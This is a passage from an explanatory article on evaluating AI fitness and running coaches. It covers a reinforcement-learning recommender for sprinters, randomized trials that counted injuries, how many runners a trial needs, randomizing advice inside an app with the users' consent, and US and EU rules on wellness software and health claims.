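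A planned trial will compare the AI coach of Oura, which makes a ring that tracks sleep and activity, with supervised interval training. According to its protocol, *The Effects of AI-Guided Exercise and a Smart Ring on Arterial Stiffness*, the researchers will measure VO2max and arterial stiffness.

### A recommender rewarded for the ratio

One study has put the workload ratio inside a learned recommender and also counted injuries. Hu, Liu and Pei (2026), in *Adaptive training load optimization for sprinters via offline reinforcement learning*, describe software that learned from past training records and did not experiment on athletes. Each day it suggested three sessions from a list of 62, and the coach could accept, change or reject them. The software learned to maximize a score:

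reward = 5 × short-term improvement + 3 × adaptation − 2 × risk flag − 10 × fatigue event − 0.5 × excess fatigue

The risk flag switches on when the ratio passes 1.5 or heart rate variability falls for at least three days. A fatigue event requires at least three of five warning signs, one of which is a ratio above 1.4, for three days in a row. The coach also saw a traffic light that could be green only if the ratio was between 0.8 and 1.3.

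Hu and colleagues compared 35 sprinters whose squad used the software with 35 from another squad at the same centre, over 4,900 athlete-days each.

| Outcome | Squad with the software | Other squad |
|---|---|---|
| Days outside a ratio of 0.8 to 1.3 | Fewer | More |
| Fatigue events | 0 | 7 |
| Injuries | 5 | 4 |

The software did well on the measures in its reward but made no visible difference to injuries. The result for fatigue events follows partly from their definition, because an athlete whose ratio stays below 1.4 must show three of the other four warning signs to count as having one. The injury counts are too small to show whether the software reduces or increases injuries, since they are compatible with it cutting them to about a quarter or multiplying them by six.

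The sprinters with the software also improved their 100 m times by 0.24 seconds more than the others, although Hu and colleagues put typical gains over 12 weeks at 0.05 to 0.15 seconds. A gap this large suggests that the squads differed in other ways. The sprinters were not randomly assigned, and Hu and colleagues say that their data cannot separate the software's effect from the effects of the coaches and the squad. They also did not test a simpler adaptive rule, so it is unknown whether the neural network added anything.

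### Trials that counted injuries

The randomized trials with injury as their main outcome mostly tested much simpler advice than an automated coach would give. The trial of the 10% rule for beginners, for example, compared two fixed schedules. The Norwegian youth football trial, which counted illnesses as well as injuries, came closest to testing an automated coach.

In the *Run Clever* trial, 839 recreational runners began the same eight-week schedule. Only 447 were still in the study after those eight weeks, and they then followed one of two 16-week programmes, which increased either the amount of fast running or the total distance. The researchers recorded injuries in 36 runners in the fast-running group and 44 in the distance group, and found no difference in risk.

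Information alone has not helped either. Fokkema, de Vos and colleagues (2019) gave online advice on reducing injury risk to randomly chosen runners entered in a race, and found no effect on the number of injuries (*Online multifactorial prevention programme has no effect*).

These trials show that sensible advice often makes no measurable difference to injuries, though they don't prove that an adaptive coach would fail. A developer therefore cannot assume that an automated coach that gives sensible advice will reduce injuries.

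### How many runners a trial needs

In the Garmin cohort, 35% of runners got injured over up to 18 months. Suppose a company wants to know whether its coach lowers that figure by a fifth, to 28%. Researchers conventionally accept a 5% chance of a false positive and want an 80% chance of detecting a real effect, which is called 80% power. The number of runners needed in each group is then approximately

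n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

With p₁ = 0.35 and p₂ = 0.28, this gives 7.85 × (0.2275 + 0.2016) ÷ 0.0049, or about 690 runners per group. Smaller effects need many more:

| Injured with the coach, instead of 35% | Runners per group | If half drop out |
|---|---|---|
| 17.5% (half as many) | 95 | 190 |
| 28% (a fifth fewer) | 690 | 1,380 |
| 31.5% (a tenth fewer) | 2,840 | 5,680 |
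| 33.25% (a twentieth fewer) | 11,500 | 23,000 |

A dropout rate of about half is realistic for beginners. *A Randomized Pilot Study Comparing the Impact of Strengthening-Based Running Training* randomized 74 novices, and 53% of one group and 42% of the other dropped out. The researchers concluded that a full trial would need 194 people, but by the formula above, a trial of that size could detect only a reduction in injuries of roughly half or more.

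Because injured runners may be the likeliest to leave, the researchers also need to contact everyone who stops using the app and ask why.

A trial of 1,380 runners is big for a university, but that is fewer than one in a thousand of Runna's about two million monthly users.

### Randomizing advice inside an app

Companies routinely show different versions of a screen to randomly chosen users, and they could test training advice the same way. In the simplest design, the app randomly assigns each consenting runner to one rule for a whole season. Half might have a 10% limit on increases in their longest run, and the other half a 20% limit.

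In a second design, the app chooses one of the two limits at random each month, and the researchers compare a runner's months under one limit with the same runner's months under the other. Age, running history and body weight are then almost the same in both sets of months. *An Evaluation of the Effect of App-Based Exercise Prescription Using Reinforcement Learning* describes a randomized crossover trial in which participants tried both a learned recommender and a control condition. They were more satisfied with the learned recommender's sessions and exercised harder in them. Neither outcome measures safety, and harder exercise might increase the risk of injury.

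Switching runners between rules works best for studying effects that come and go quickly, such as soreness the next morning. It works poorly for stress fractures, because a fracture in April may have begun with running that the app allowed under the other rule in March. Researchers could use longer blocks and ignore the first weeks of each, but an injury may end a runner's participation. For injuries that develop slowly, it is better to keep each runner on one rule.

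The main ethical question is consent. In 2014 researchers from Facebook and Cornell reported that they had altered the news feeds of about 689,000 people to see whether it changed their moods. They relied on the site's general terms of use for consent, and many people objected. A trial of training advice could cause a fracture, so the app should ask users directly and let them leave the trial without losing the product. Both rules should be ones a competent coach might choose, so no group should train without a limit. An independent board should be able to stop the trial early, as happened with encainide and flecainide in CAST. The company should exclude children and people with a recent stress fracture unless it designs a separate trial for them.

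A randomized trial can be more ethical than changing an algorithm for every user at once. Both involve trying something unproven on people, but only the trial has a comparison group to show whether the change hurt them. When a company lengthens the return to running after a holiday, as Runna did, it could first offer the change to a random half of consenting users.

### After release

A trial result applies to the version of the coach that the researchers tested. Developers change prompts, thresholds and language models often, so a company would have to repeat the cheaper tests after each change and the trial after a major one. It could also keep a small random group, perhaps 2% of consenting users, on the simple plan to measure how often people get injured without the coach's advice.

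A trial that found a benefit overall could easily miss a lack of benefit, or an increase in injuries, among women. About 22% of the runners in the Garmin cohort were women. If a trial of 1,380 runners had the same mix, each arm would include about 150 women, enough to detect a fall in injuries from 35% to about 21% but not to 28%. The same problem applies to people over 60 and those with previous stress fractures, so the company should either recruit more of them or follow them for longer after release. Schaffarczyk and Sperlich point out that women are also often underrepresented in studies of training guided by heart rate variability.

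### Regulation

US law does not treat software as a medical device if it only encourages a healthy lifestyle and is unrelated to preventing or treating a disease or condition. In its guidance on general wellness products, revised in January 2026, the Food and Drug Administration also says it does not intend to enforce device rules against low-risk products that make only wellness claims, such as helping people track exercise or improve their endurance. A claim to prevent stress fractures is harder to classify, because a stress fracture is arguably a condition. Patel and Thng's article states that Google's coach is "intended for general wellness and fitness purposes only", while Google's help page says that staying within the target load can help reduce the risk of injuries.

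Advertising law is stricter about evidence. The US Federal Trade Commission requires companies to have competent and reliable scientific evidence for health claims before they make them. Its 2022 guidance says this will generally mean randomized controlled trials in people. The rule covers claims about sports injuries. In 2012 the commission barred a company called Brain-Pad from claiming without adequate evidence that its mouthguards reduced the risk of concussion. Runna's comparison of its app's users with a benchmark from an old review is not a randomized trial.

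In the European Union, the Medical Device Regulation excludes software intended for lifestyle and well-being. Its definition of a medical device covers the prediction and prevention of disease but, for injuries, only diagnosis, monitoring, treatment, alleviation and compensation. An app that only aims to prevent injuries in healthy runners may therefore fall outside the definition, whereas one that monitors a runner's existing stress fracture probably falls within it. In either case, EU consumer law prohibits misleading claims, and authorities can require a company to prove a factual claim. The EU's AI Act requires chatbot providers to make sure people know they are talking to a machine, but it does not require a fitness coach outside the medical rules to prove that its advice works. A company that promises only a more active life can therefore sell its coach on both sides of the Atlantic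 without tracking injuries.
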